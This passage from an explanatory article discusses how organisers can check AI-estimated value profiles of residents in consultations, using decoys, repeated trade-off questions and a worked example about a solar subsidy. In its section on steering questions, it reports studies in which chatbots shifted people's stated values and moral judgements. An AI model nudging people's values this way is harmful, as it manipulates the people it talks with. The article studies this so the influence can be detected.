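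A single blind choice is still modest evidence. If accurate profiles win 79 percent of such comparisons and useless ones win half, a win raises the probability that a profile is accurate from 50 percent to about 61 percent. Decoys are more useful for judging the software as a whole. If several hundred residents accept their own profiles no more often than decoys, organisers should not rely on anyone's acceptance.

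An easier addition is to ask each person whether the profile would also fit most of her neighbours. Dickson and Kelly cite an experiment in which people rated a generic sketch as more accurate than their real results but less specific to them, so people can notice when a profile is generic if someone asks.

### Questions that steer

Questioning can also change the values it is supposed to check. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 American adults advised people facing three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in a city where one's partner doesn't want to live. After each one, they answered 19 items about their own values from Schwartz's questionnaire. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations. The researchers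 told the models to help people reason but not to recommend anything or promote any value.

The conversations still shifted people's answers towards personal interests and away from social ones, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the six-point scale compared with the readers, a small to medium effect. Most of the shift came from higher ratings for values such as achievement and power, while concern for others hardly fell. By the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI system, the difference had almost disappeared. How much people liked or trusted the model did not predict how far their answers shifted, so asking them whether they felt influenced may not reveal the influence.

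The conversations took about four minutes longer than the reading, so some of the effect may have come from the extra time to think. Either way, a profile recorded at the end of a chat may describe a temporary state that the chat produced.

Waiting before asking again helps with influence that fades, but some influence lasts. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which five minutes with a chatbot instructed to shift people's moral judgements changed them for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. Showing people a profile can also influence them. Dickson and Kelly describe a study in which people who read in an astrological profile that they were dominant and fond of change later rated themselves higher on those traits than people who read the opposite. The transition stories in moral graph elicitation carry a similar risk, and Klingefjord and colleagues say they don't know how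 much a convincing story can sway the vote.

However, a method that never changed anyone's mind would be useless for reflection. Ludwig and colleagues want people to revise hasty decisions, and the resident may be glad that a question made her think of tenants. To help distinguish reflection from steering, organisers could randomly assign residents to questioners who raise the considerations in different orders and with different emphasis. The questioner's emphasis probably matters little if residents reach similar conclusions with every questioner, but if their conclusions vary with the questioner, the estimates partly reflect the questioner's influence. Similar conclusions would still not rule out a bias shared by all the questioners, and the three models in Rahman and colleagues' experiment apparently shared one.

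### Effort, privacy and drop-out

Some people may not want to write even a sentence, so fifteen minutes with a chatbot is a lot to ask of them. In the Dutch energy consultation, more than a third of participants wrote no motivation. Experiments provide little evidence about such people because they recruit willing participants. *Is That Clear?* (2026), an experiment on clarifying questions from language models, recruited its 180 participants from an online research platform. Each had completed at least 200 earlier studies with an approval rate above 99 percent. They were paid £3 for a session that took a median of 17 minutes and were promised a small bonus for careful answers.

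People who drop out of a check can distort its results. Suppose 500 residents begin a check, 300 finish it, and 240 of those approve their estimates. The organisers could report 80 percent approval, but the figure for all 500 could be anywhere from 48 percent, if none of the 200 who left would have approved, to 88 percent, if all of them would have. Organisers could save effort by starting with the residents whose answers conflict most, as Liscio and colleagues propose for the energy consultation, but they would also need to check some residents at random to find estimates that look consistent but are wrong.

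Letting people object to an estimate favours those with time and confidence. Zaghouani warns that participants with more time or digital skill may dominate the challenges as well as the discussion, and allows small groups extra challenges partly for this reason. Staff time also limits how many disputes can be settled. Zaghouani estimates that staff review would take half an hour for 500 participants and more than 24 hours for 50,000.

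Linking a clause in the summary to a comment makes the summary easier to check, but in a small town the link may reveal who wrote the comment, and people who expect this may write less frankly. Zaghouani recommends letting participants choose who can see the links and keeping less of the data after the deliberation. A file of residents' values is sensitive even without the comments, because a campaign could use it to target those residents. For the same reason, decoys should be invented profiles, not those of real neighbours.

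### One resident's check

The following check is an illustration. It combines ideas from the published work, and nobody has tested the combination.

A resident voted for a solar subsidy and left three remarks: the scheme must be "sustainable", the panels will pay for themselves in eight years, and the scheme shouldn't be only for people who own a roof. The software estimates from her vote and remarks that she puts the environment first, thrift second and fairness to tenants third.

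Before showing her anything, the organisers ask what mattered most to her, so that the estimate can't influence her answer. She writes that the town shouldn't end up paying for the scheme forever.

Next she sees two short profiles, and the organisers tell her that one is a decoy but not which one. The decoy puts thrift first and the environment second, and otherwise matches the estimate of her values. She has to choose between them before she sees the evidence for the estimate, because she would recognise her own remarks in it. She picks the decoy. Her choice gives the organisers a reason to recheck how the estimate ranks thrift and the environment, though one choice doesn't show that the decoy is right.

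The organisers then show her the software's estimate with the evidence for each value. The only evidence that she values the environment is her use of the word "sustainable". She explains that she meant affordable in the long run, so they count the remark as evidence of thrift instead. They don't ask her to justify the original estimate, because doing so might lead her to believe it.

Thrift and fairness to tenants are still hard to rank, so they ask her about a trade-off. A scheme for homeowners only would save her €60 a year, and a scheme open to tenants would save her €40. They first ask whether she would give up €20 a year so that tenants can join. After some unrelated questions, they ask whether she would keep tenants out to save €20 a year. She says no both times, so her first answer favours thrift and her second favours fairness, although both questions offer the same two schemes.

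Three weeks later, without using a chatbot or showing her the estimate, they ask what mattered to her and repeat both versions of the trade-off in the opposite order. She again mentions the cost and says no to both questions. People often waver on hard trade-offs, but someone answering at random would say no all four times only once in 16. Her answer probably depends on the wording, and repeating the questions more times would not settle it.

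The organisers record a value as settled if the evidence is consistent across questions and over time, contested if it conflicts, and unknown if there is too little of it.

| Value | Evidence after the check | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Thrift | Two remarks, one with her correction, and the same unprompted answer three weeks apart | Settled as something she cares about, but not as more important than fairness |
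| Fairness to tenants | One remark, and answers to the trade-off that depend on its wording | Contested |
| Environment | None, since the only remark was about cost | Unknown |

"Unknown" means that nobody has asked her about the environment, not that she is indifferent to it. Based on the first estimate, the council would have counted her as a likely supporter of a carbon levy that raises bills. The corrected record gives it no reason to do so, and if the levy comes up, the council will have to ask her.
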